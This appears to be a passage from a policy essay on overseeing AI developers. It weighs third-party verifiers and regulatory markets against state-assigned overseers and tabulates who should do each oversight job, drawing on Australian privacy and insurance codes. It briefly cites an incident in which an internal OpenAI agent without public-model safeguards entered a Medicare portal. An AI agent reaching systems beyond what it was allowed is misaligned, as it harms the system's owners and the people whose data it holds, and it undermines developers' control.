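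Their main remedy is to separate the people who pay from the people who evaluate. A fund would pay the verifiers, and a public or independent body would decide who qualifies. An arbitrator would settle disputes about access. If a developer withheld evidence, the verifier could publish a finding that it had too little evidence to judge, so the developer would gain nothing. Anthropic's policy proposals, as the Assembly committee quotes them, also include government or pooled funding for evaluators.

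Another danger is that developers who can choose their regulator may choose the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark answer that a lenient regulator would miss the government's targets and lose its licence. This is convincing for self-driving cars, because a government can count accidents, but much less convincing for catastrophes, which are rare. A careless regulator and a careful one could both report zero disasters for ten years. To tell them apart, the government would have to judge their methods, which requires the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

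The small number of developers makes this worse. Suppose six developers share three overseers equally. If one developer switches, its old overseer loses half its clients. If the government revokes one overseer's licence, two developers must choose between the two remaining overseers. Credit bureaus have the same problem with Australia's four major banks, which are too important to cut off. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical study of regulatory markets, asks whether start-up overseers could survive without being bought by an AI company, and argues for paying regulators in ways that reward vigilance.

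Having the state assign and rotate overseers would remove most of the incentive to shop around, but also much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on for innovation. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for frontier models, but a market might work better for ordinary business software, which has many more customers and more measurable harms.

An overseer would also need the right to examine more than finished products. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a verifier's findings should apply only to the version and use it has tested. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a verifier would have learned nothing about it by testing those models.

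### Who should do which job

The combination in the table below is an inference from the Australian record, and no government has proposed it. The independent checker is its weakest part, because the insurers' committee enforces a voluntary code in a long-established industry, and nobody in Australia has tried such a body on technology that changes as quickly as AI.

| Job | Who should do it | Australian evidence |
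|---|---|---|
| Set the minimum duty and decide whom it binds | The state | The APPs cover companies outside ADIA, whereas only five members signed the biometrics code |
| Draft the technical detail | Industry, with a regulator that can reject weak clauses or write its own | Industry revised the search engine code in about three months, but eSafety had to replace two other codes |
| Record and look for incidents | Each developer | ADIA and the credit bureaus both start from companies' own records, which can miss or hide problems |
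| Check those records | An independent body that the state assigns, with funding fixed in advance | Equifax audits its own customers and reported no significant findings; the insurers' committee led insurers to repay A$2.9 million in a year |
| Receive incident reports | The state, through a staffed contact point | OpenAI's email about Medicare sat in a public inbox, and ADIA's annual reports are hard to find |
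| Decide complaints from people or organisations harmed | An independent ombudsman that also handles other disputes | The insurance privacy adjudicator received five complaints; AFCA receives thousands about credit reporting alone |
| Order audits and name companies that break the rules | The independent body | The insurers' committee publicly sanctioned Allianz and AIG, but kept another insurer anonymous |
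| Impose large penalties or stop a product | The state, through the regulator and the courts | There is no public record of ADIA expelling anyone; the Commissioner won A$5.8 million from Australian Clinical Labs, though it took over three years |
| Review the whole scheme | A reviewer whom the state appoints | ADIA chose a former chair of its own privacy committee for the 2026 review |
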